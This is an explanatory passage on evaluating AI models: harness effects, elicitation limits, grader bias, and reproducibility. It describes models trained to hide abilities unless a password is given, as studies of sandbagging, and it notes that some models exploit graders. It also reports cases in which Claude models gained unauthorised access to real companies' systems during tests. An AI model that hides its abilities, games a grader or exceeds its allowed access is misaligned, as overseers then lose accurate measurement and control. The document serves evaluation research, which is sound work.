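Evaluators often give safety tests to a bare model, although companies deploy the model inside a harness. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a harness changes the results, using 2,617 questions from four benchmarks that measure social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Six models answered every question in four configurations, which gave 62,808 results. Before collecting the data, Gringras set a margin of two percentage points for treating two configurations as equivalent.

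| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use of the model | 72.8% | |
| Reasoning loop without tools | 72.1% | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| A critic reviews each draft | 72.2% | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.0) |
| Map-reduce | 65.5% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

A map-reduce harness splits a task into parts, has the model work on each part separately and merges the results. The average safety score stayed within the two-point margin with the reasoning loop and with the critic, but map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

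Most of the questions were multiple choice, which explained much of the loss. Gringras traced 1,285 calls to the models and found that the splitting step passed the answer options to at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts, although those calls did receive the safety instructions. The model therefore usually worked on a question without seeing the options, then had to choose one at the end.

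Gringras next built a version of map-reduce that copied the options into every call, and tested it on questions about bias and misconceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76.3% when asked directly, 45.9% with ordinary map-reduce and 65.5% with the new version, so restoring the options recovered 64% of the loss. The recovery was 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, 73% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 had lost too little for a meaningful figure.

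A separate experiment asked five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the share of safe answers by 5.7 points for misconceptions, 16.2 for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy. These differences were generally larger than the effects of the harnesses. Many of the bias questions give too little detail to support an answer, and a model replying freely could explain that. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, the open-ended form lowered scores by 9.2 points because models could no longer recognise the right answer among the options.

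Gringras concludes that the loss under map-reduce was mainly a change in what the test measured, and reports that harness effects were typically under two points when the format stayed the same. The first conclusion is well supported for Opus, but other models still had substantial losses after the options were restored. GPT-5.2 scored 8.7 points below its direct score and DeepSeek 10.8. The format experiment may have been too small to detect losses of this size, since for one model on its 60 bias questions it could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. A configuration error also limited all answers to 1,024 tokens, half the planned allowance for the harnesses.

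The average of −7.3 also hides opposite effects. Map-reduce lowered Opus's overall score by 15.6 points and raised Llama 4's by 0.9. On sycophancy alone, it made Opus 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 18.8 points better. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed effect for the harness or the model.

Removing the options changes the task under the rule for admissible changes, so the ordinary map-reduce score can't show that a model became less safe on the original task. The score is still a fair warning to anyone who runs multiple-choice safety tests through such a harness. For a claim about how a model usually behaves, the evaluator should use the harness and question format of the intended deployment. Choosing a harness because it gives the safest score would be as misleading as choosing a prompt for the same reason.

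### When to stop

Evaluators can't try every combination of elicitation methods, so they need a rule for when to stop. A natural rule is to stop when further effort no longer helps. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by checking whether more compute still raises the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve. METR's stopping rule requires evaluators to deal with every spurious failure, and then with all the major types of failure, or with only the five most important if new types keep appearing. The last option is a limit on effort, because it lets the team stop while it is still making progress.

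A plateau is evidence only about the factors that the evaluator varied. HealthBench scores levelled off as runs got longer, but not as the number of runs increased. Similarly, if the evaluator had changed only the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score might have levelled off far below what it reached with a new harness.

Another approach is to limit elicitation to the resources of a stated user. UK AISI considers how well different malicious actors could apply elicitation techniques, what they know about the subject and how much computing they can afford. For the hotel chain, the limit is $2 per fault, and the evaluator can stop there even if the score is still rising. But the evaluator must review a limit in dollars when prices change. If the price of tokens halves, $2 buys twice as many, and on UK AISI's cyber tasks each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points.

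AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The rule suits questions about economics better than questions about a model's limits. For example, if $2 runs succeed 10% of the time and $10 runs succeed 40% of the time, the costs per success are $20 and $25. The rule would select the smaller budget, even though the model succeeds four times as often with the larger one.

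Neither a plateau nor a spending limit shows whether the elicitation methods work well. Researchers can check this by testing the methods on a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. It tested ordinary password-locked models and a new type that resists elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both types, while activation steering (altering a model's internal signals as it runs) failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the new type. The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible, and its results suggest that combining techniques also helps.

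METR suggests, but doesn't insist on, running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the lock changes the final score. If the elicitation method misses an ability that researchers deliberately hid, its failure to find an ability in other models is weak evidence that they lack it. Success is harder to interpret because a deliberately trained lock may differ from whatever keeps an ability hidden in an ordinary model, including any tendency to underperform on purpose.

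Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning a model to imitate people may miss an ability if the model would do better with a strategy that no person uses. There may also be too few examples for the training to work. Fine-tuning can also overstate what the model could originally do, because enough training on a task can teach it a new skill. Keeping the final test items out of the training data guards against memorised answers, but it can't show whether the model had a general skill before the training.

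An evaluator who claims that a model can do something may stop searching at the first success that holds up on new items. The hotel chain's evaluator can stop at the chain's spending limit. Claiming that attackers with certain resources cannot do something with the model requires much more evidence. Performance must level off well before the attackers' budget runs out, under several harnesses, and the elicitation methods must have recovered abilities hidden in a test model on similar tasks. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and to have another team try to improve it.

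## Testing a result across graders

The same output can get different scores because two graders may accept different answers. An evaluator can check for this without rerunning the model by saving the 200 repairs and having a program, a language model and a person each score them.

### How each kind of grader errs

A program grades by a fixed rule, such as a set of hidden tests or an answer key. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that this is easy to set up for multiple-choice questions. A program gives the same verdict every time, so it also repeats its errors. It may pass repairs that work only on the tested dates, which some models exploit, or reject right answers in an unexpected form. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that automation can push evaluators towards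 measuring whatever a machine can score. Hidden tests show whether the code runs, for example, but not how easily the hotel chain's engineers can read it.

A language model can judge whether code is readable, but its verdict can depend on irrelevant factors, such as which model wrote an answer or the order in which answers appear. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families choose the better of two answers. Each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after controlling for quality, and swapping the order of the answers reversed 55% of the verdicts. Order affects newer graders much less. In Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five newer graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, gave the same verdict in both orders for 79% to 89% of comparisons.

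Human graders can recognise a good repair in an unfamiliar form, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other. They also aren't always more accurate than automated ones. RAND reported average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its language-model graders, and the best of them did as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts at a far lower cost.

### Random disagreement

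A grader may accept a repair on one run and reject it on the next. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured this by running three open models as graders three times each, with the same prompt and settings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. The graders' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when they checked summaries for factual errors, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared chatbot conversations. Even the most consistent grader gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61% of conversations.

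Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off random sampling lowered accuracy slightly, though by no more than the usual variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero mostly hides a grader's inconsistency. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) argue in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that the resulting verdict is still one draw from the grader's range of possible verdicts, and that repeating it doesn't make it correct. Recent graders are more consistent, at least on some tasks. In Han and Kim's repeated trials, the five graders reached the same verdict three times in a row for 81% to 100% of comparisons.

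### Bias, and rotating the graders

Repeated runs can't remove a grader's bias, such as a preference for long answers, because it pushes every run in the same direction. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such biases are. Three models answered 80 two-part questions ten times each, and five language models, including the three being tested, scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores given by the three tested models, using one answer per question.

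| Model scored | Qwen 2.5 7B as grader | Llama 3.3 70B as grader | GPT-5.2 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

Qwen ranked itself first, although the other graders ranked it last. Its lead in its own grading is within the margin of error, but even a tie for first would be a serious mistake. GPT-5.2's lead over Llama was 0.1 points when Llama graded and 1.8 points when GPT-5.2 graded. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a single grader's bias can differ by up to 1.7 points from one model to another, while competing models are often less than 0.5 points apart.

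More questions don't help. With one answer per question and one grader picked at random from the five, the variance of a model's average score over n questions is

V = (variance from questions, answers and residual noise)/n + variance between graders.

For Llama, the variance with 80 questions is 2.25/80 + 0.50. The choice of grader contributes a standard deviation of 0.71 points, and everything else contributes 0.17. With 800 questions, the 0.17 would fall to 0.05, but the 0.71 would stay the same.

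Zhu and colleagues rotate five graders across the 80 questions. Grader 1 scores questions 1, 6, 11 and so on, grader 2 scores questions 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each grader scores 16 in total. The rotation is the same for every model, so the differences between graders cancel. This takes no more grading than using a single grader.

The rotated score still includes the panel's average bias, so it is too high if all five graders are too lenient. Rotation also only partly removes favouritism. A grader that adds a full point to its own answers still adds 0.2 points to its model's average. It is safer to choose graders from model families that aren't being tested.

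An evaluator can also test for favouritism directly. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model that predicts each score from the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the combination of the two. The combination term measures how much more generous a grader is to one model than the grader's general leniency and that model's quality would predict. Human scores for the same answers help to separate favouritism from real quality. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but do not show how common the bias is.

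### The grader's own prompt

A language-model grader also has a prompt, and its wording matters. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three trivial kinds of edit to the prompts of seven graders: typos, line breaks and synonyms. They then fitted the educational-testing formula for capability, adapted to graded scores,

P(score ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − β_k)),

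where θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the quality at which a score of k or more becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the grader distinguishes quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but θ is the same for all of them, so the analysis can separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the answers.

Choi and colleagues set two requirements for graders. The spread of quality among answers with the same score had to vary by no more than 10% between prompt versions, and at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between answers. No grader met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of four criteria for summaries, but no grader met both on any criterion for images.

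More detailed instructions generally made the graders more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation was, the variation between prompts fell from 28% to 10% with detailed instructions, and to 1% when the grader also reasoned step by step. But the same changes raised the variation for GPT-4o-mini from 11% to 47%, so an evaluator should test a new grading prompt before relying on it.

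The analysis also found that the graders differed from people in two ways. On text, the graders' estimates of quality generally rose with the human scores, but the graders used the scale differently, which rescaling can largely correct. For some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. This suggests that the graders were judging a different quality, a problem that rescaling can't fix.

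### Checking a grader against people

The following procedure estimates a grader's errors and corrects the score for them:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs, with enough from each model, and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. Measure how far the grader agrees with the people, and the people with each other, beyond what chance would produce.
3. For each model, estimate the share of right answers that the grader passes and the share of wrong answers that it passes.
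4. Use these rates to correct each model's score and widen its error interval.
5. Repeat the work with a grader of a different origin.

The sample used to check a grader has to be representative because graders make more errors on difficult outputs. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a figure from 0 to 1, was 0.67 on a sample weighted towards hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one.

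Despite the 0.92 figure, the rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates rest on only 38 and 21 responses, so the variation could be due to chance. A larger check on matched cases gives stronger evidence that the scorer's errors vary with the prompt. According to the scorer, telling a model that it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. According to a more careful rater, itself a language model, the increase was 2.3 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

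For step 2, raw agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is a poor way to compare graders across test sets because it depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right repairs and 10% of wrong ones. If 60% of the repairs are right, the grader agrees with the truth 90% of the time, chance agreement is 51.6%, and kappa is 0.79. If 95% are right, the same grader still agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.43. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of right answers that a grader passes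 and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, which gives 90% in both cases.

### Correcting the score

Of every 100 repairs, 60 are right, and this grader passes 54 of them. It also passes 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so it reports 58%. In general,

reported rate = sθ + f(1 − θ),

where θ is the true rate, s is the share of right answers that the grader passes and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Solving for θ gives

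θ = (reported rate − f)/(s − f) = (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The correction is needed even if the grader's errors are random, because in this example the grader has more right answers to reject than wrong ones to accept. If half the answers were right, the two kinds of error would cancel, and if fewer than half were right, this grader would overstate the score.

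Suppose a second model also scores 58%, but its wrong repairs look more convincing, so the grader passes 20% of them. Its true rate is (0.58 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 54%. An evaluator who used the first model's error rates for both would report a tie and miss a gap of nearly six points.

Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the weaker model appear clearly better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma and Qwen on biology questions and found that Gemma was truly 4.8 points ahead. The grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, it appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was only 0.09), and because the correction divides by s − f, such a small value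 magnifies any error. With separate rates for each model, the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler got better results from prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the human-labelled score by the difference in the grader's pass rate between the labelled sample and the full test. The adjusted scores showed the right leader but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points, so a grader this weak needs to be replaced.

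The correction also adds uncertainty, because the grader's error rates are estimates. Suppose people label 100 of the first model's repairs, all from outside the 200, and find that 60 are right. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval around the corrected 60% is about 11 points either way, compared with 7 for the uncorrected 58%. The 100 human labels alone would give an interval of 10 points either way, so using the grader has not made the estimate more precise. If the grader had scored 20,000 repairs, the corrected interval would be about 7 points either way. A language-model grader is therefore worth correcting when it scores far more items than people can label.

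### What a second grader adds

When *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) replaced a GPT grader with a Claude one for one type of question, every system's score fell by 9.2 to 15.3 points, but the gaps between systems that its conclusions depend on remained. This test therefore supports claims about large differences between systems, but not about their absolute level of performance. A gap of less than about six points might have disappeared, because the drop in score varied by that much between systems.

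Rankings are sometimes less stable than this. Han and Kim had their five graders judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. Depending on the grader, the correlation between its ranking of nine systems and the users' ranking was between 0.17 and 0.89.

They also tested whether agreement between two companies' graders makes a conclusion safer. Users had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked that favourite in 22 pairs and got the same pair wrong, so the second grader added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring another grader to agree with Luna removed most of its errors, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human labels, an evaluator couldn't have known whether a second grader would remove errors or add nothing.

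Shared mistakes reduce what agreement is worth, and a formula estimates by how much. If the errors of k graders have an average correlation r, the graders are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent graders of the same quality would almost never have been wrong.

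Using graders from different model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the same formula, two graders from one family are equivalent to 1.3 independent graders, and two from different families to 1.5. Using a different type of grader may help more, but the evaluator still needs human labels to check whether the graders' errors overlap.

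### When people disagree

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, but often neither is true. For the chatbot conversations in *Rating Roulette*, human raters gave the same verdict 83% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.48.

Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Two programmers may disagree about a repair that fixes the booking fault but renames the function, because the instructions don't cover renaming. Adding a rule resolves this. In a set of news summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier discuss, agreement among expert raters rose from 0.41 to 0.71 in a second round of labelling. Agreement can also rise because raters learn each other's habits, so the best test of new instructions is to give them to new raters. If those raters agree, the evaluator can relabel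 the sample, correct the score and report it with the instructions and the level of agreement. Until new raters agree, the labels can't support a claim about the model, because it isn't clear what the score measures.

Raters can also disagree when they all understand the instructions, because they interpret the concept itself differently. The experts' alpha for the same summaries was 0.80 on factual consistency but 0.40 on relevance, which depends on which parts of a story a reader considers important. To distinguish this kind of disagreement from carelessness, an evaluator can ask raters to label some items again a few weeks later. If they have discussed the instructions and repeat their own earlier labels but still disagree with each other, they probably hold different standards.

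A majority vote hides such differences. Kohli used questions with 100 human labels each and counted the majority answer as correct, so a grader that agreed with a minority of 45 was marked wrong. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible minority views, though Kohli found about the same overlap on a separate task, where graders chose the better of two answers.

When people disagree about what counts as readable, or about any other contested concept, the evaluator should report whose standard the score reflects and how far people differ. For example, a report might say that 70% of the repairs were readable to at least three of the hotel chain's five engineers, and 40% to all five. It shouldn't average these figures into a single corrected readability score. If one model leads under every engineer's standard, the evaluator can still report that these engineers would find its code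 more readable.

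## Having another evaluator repeat the work

One team can vary the prompt, the harness and the grader and still carry the same mistake, such as a wrong answer key, through every run. Often, somebody outside the team has to find it. But people use "repeated" for four checks, which differ in how much the second attempt shares with the original.

| Check | Shared with the original | What agreement supports | What disagreement may mean |
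|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun: the same team runs the evaluation again | Everything except chance | The score wasn't a fluke of one run | Chance, or a change in the model |
| Code repeat: another team runs the original code | Items, prompts, harness, grader | The first team reported its result accurately | An unrecorded setting, or a different provider |
| Rebuild: another team writes its own code from the written description | Items and stated method | The description is complete, and no bug in the original code produced the score | A gap in the description, or a bug in either version |
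| Fresh test: another team tests the same claim with its own tasks and tools | Only the claim | The claim holds beyond the original setup | The claim was too broad, or one of the tests is flawed |

The first three checks correspond roughly to what philosophers call replication, and the fresh test to robustness. The checks take more work further down the table, and a disagreement gets harder to explain. If a rerun of the 200 hotel-style faults gives 55% instead of 62%, there are only a few possible causes, but if another team gets 55% with its own faults and harness, there are dozens. It therefore makes sense to start at the top of the table.

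### Why reruns differ

Even at temperature zero, when a language model always takes the most probable token, its output can vary between runs because of rounding errors. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The chips that run language models make much smaller rounding errors, but the order in which they add can also vary, depending on how many users' requests the provider is processing in the same batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these errors can change which one the model picks, and that affects the rest of the answer.

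Longer tasks have more tokens that could flip. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, a 100-token answer would change about 1% of the time, but a 20,000-token run would change about 86% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, since there are many ways to write a correct repair.

Other causes are easier to overlook, such as a provider storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money, or applying sampling settings that nobody wrote down. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two open models, E and F, on a set of hacking challenges called Intercode. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%, but Model F was much less sensitive, possibly because it ran with two further settings that exclude unlikely tokens and Model E didn't. Two evaluators who both report "temperature 1"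 may therefore be running quite different tests if their other sampling settings differ.

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. The second evaluator then gets a different score even though neither evaluator made a mistake. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, to repeat a run, outsiders need stable access to the same model version even after the developer has replaced it.

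The hacking challenges indicate how much results vary between runs. Each model tried each of the 79 challenges ten times. Model E had a mix of successes and failures on 39 challenges, and Model F on 45, so for about half the challenges a single run couldn't show how the model would do on the next one. The temperature was 0.7, so deliberate sampling probably caused most of the variation, and rounding alone would cause less.

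The total score varies less than the results on individual tasks because the flips partly cancel. Even so, with one prompt, Model F's success rate on Intercode had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points between attempts. Two single runs would then differ by more than 5.5 × √2, or 7.8 points, about a third of the time. If each evaluator averages five runs, that threshold falls to 3.5 points. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but hardly fell over the next five, so five seems a reasonable default.

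Researchers at Princeton also ran each task five times in their study of reliability in the engineering sense, which covered more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that an average doesn't show whether an agent (a model acting through tools) fails the same tasks every time or different ones. Suppose two agents each repair an average of 70% of the hotel chain's 200 faults. One repairs the same 140 every time, so the chain can give the other 60 to a programmer. The other agent has a 70% chance of repairing each fault, so it repairs a given fault five times in a row only 17% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which repairs to check.

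The Princeton researchers call this consistency. Their framework also covers robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Newer models may do better, but the finding is still a reason to measure consistency directly instead of assuming that it rises with accuracy.

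### Running the same code

Rerunning the first team's code shows that the team didn't misreport its result, but it also repeats any bugs in that code. The instructions for one Intercode challenge referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another challenge, both models failed all ten times, and their transcripts showed that the test environment couldn't reach an online file that opened normally in a browser. A second laboratory using the same code and environment would have recorded the same failures and reported that it had reproduced the score.

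Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs of such faults and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults don't fully explain these failures, because a stronger model could often have worked around them. Still, the scores may be too low by an unknown amount. The Princeton researchers found a similar problem in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test whose answer key contained errors. When the key marked a confident model's correct answer as wrong, the model looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

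A second team should therefore read some transcripts, including those from tasks that no model solves, before it reports that it has reproduced a score.

### Rebuilding the test

The government network that later published *Best Practice* began its joint work with a pilot that was close to a rebuild. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five points.

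The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the way their programs extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. The British score was 94.8%. The remaining gap is small, but the ranges given by the stated margins, 0.6 points for Britain and 0.5 for the United States, don't overlap. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, so a different choice of examples could explain Britain's lower score.

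This case is encouraging because three capable teams found the cause of a disagreement within weeks. But teams that debug only when their scores differ will tend to stop once the scores match, and they have no reason to look for a bug they all share. The institutes discussed registering an experiment's design in advance, which would help. Teams could also agree to inspect a fixed number of transcripts whether or not their scores match.

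Without the original code, a second evaluator has to rely on the written description, and most published results omit at least one basic setting. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company now advises developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Even a long description can mislead. In the body of Seah and colleagues' report, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises and Model F is largely unaffected, but the summary of key findings reverses the two. A team that relied on the summary would tune the wrong model's temperature and could discover the mistake only from the data.

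### Testing the claim afresh

In the same pilot, the three institutes deliberately let their methods differ for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. They measured performance by F1, given here as a percentage.

| Institute | Prompting | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
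| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

All of these scores are valid. The American one is the best evidence of what the model can do on this test, and the British one is closer to what a user would get from a plain request. If the model were reported to score 83% without a description of the prompting, neither of the other institutes would reproduce that result in a fresh test. The institutes found that reporting the spread of scores across methods described the model better than reporting any single score.

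Changing the tasks as well can move the score much further. Seah and colleagues also used Cybench, a set of 40 harder hacking challenges.

| Model | Intercode | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

If one team had used Intercode and another Cybench, their estimates of Model E's success rate on hacking challenges would have differed by 57 points. Both teams would have found Model E ahead, but the evidence for that ranking is weaker than the table suggests because the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

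Many institutes can take part in an evaluation without repeating its tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the network's second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise, which included the hacking challenges, examined this again, using agents that could leak private information or help with fraud. It involved institutes from eight countries and the European Commission, two models, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. But Singapore ran the main tests, once for each model and language, while the other institutes mainly translated the tasks and labelled the transcripts.

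This part of the exercise therefore mainly repeated the grading. Depending on the language, one language-model grader disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. People disagreed too, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the names. Human labellers who understand each language are valuable, but nine sets of labels on transcripts from one testing system can't reveal a fault in that system. Poorly translated tools did cause some failures, and the institutes could correct only part of the problem.

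### The dispute over voting questions

An evaluator and a developer may also disagree about which system the evaluator tested. Before the American elections of November 2026, a consulting firm tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude, for example, gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

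Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had put some of the questions through the company's developer interface, which lets a program send requests directly to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results from both routes in a separate internal study.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because voters use the website, and the instructions and safeguards that a company adds there are part of the setup. The reply is appropriate because it tests the one facet in dispute, but NPR's account doesn't give the numbers needed to judge how much it settles. If a third of the answers were wrong on both routes, and the testers had put 200 separate questions to each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about nine points either way. Narrowing that to five points would take about 680 questions per route, or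 fewer if both routes received the same questions. On the evidence so far, Claude's high error rate is unlikely to be only an effect of the developer interface, but the figure of one in three is less certain for the website.

The same argument arose two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) describes a January 2024 test in which about 50 experts asked five models election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The testers acknowledged that chatbot websites don't always give the same answers. Meta objected that the public wouldn't ask its Llama 2 model election questions, and the testers pointed to public chatbots that ran on it. The two tests used different models and questions, so the fall from 50% to 13.9% doesn't measure progress. In both election years, though, the tests found that chatbots gave voters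 wrong information.

A third team that repeated the 2026 test today might find fewer errors. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so fewer errors from Copilot now wouldn't show that the October result was wrong.

### Independence and access

A second evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer. Government institutes don't have that reason, but they still need pre-release access, which companies often grant voluntarily. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest and from choosing for themselves which risks to test. It also says the science is too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe.

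Technical independence matters as much as financial independence. An evaluator with its own funding who runs the developer's items in the developer's harness has done a code repeat. Evaluators who share a supplier can also lack technical independence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the evaluations to the internet. Any second evaluator who used that partner's tests could have had the same problem.

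What outsiders can test depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Test what users get | Abilities hidden by safeguards, and any danger before release |
| Black-box, before release | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes from a version that doesn't refuse | The model's internal workings |
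| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities of tokens | Full internals and retraining |
| White-box | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | How the developer trained it, unless the developer explains |

Testing the public product is enough for claims about what voters or the hotel chain's engineers will get. But an outsider who can't fine-tune the model can't rule out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, which matters when the claim is that attackers cannot do something with the model. Companies worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or help attackers, and that supervising it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and practices from other industries could probably contain both problems.

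Time is another limit. UK AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. UK AISI had earlier estimated that light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report, and that its most thorough assessments take several weeks. A week is enough to find an obvious danger, but too short for the search needed to support a claim that a model cannot do something.

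### Judging the evidence without rerunning it

A second evaluator can contribute without running any tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

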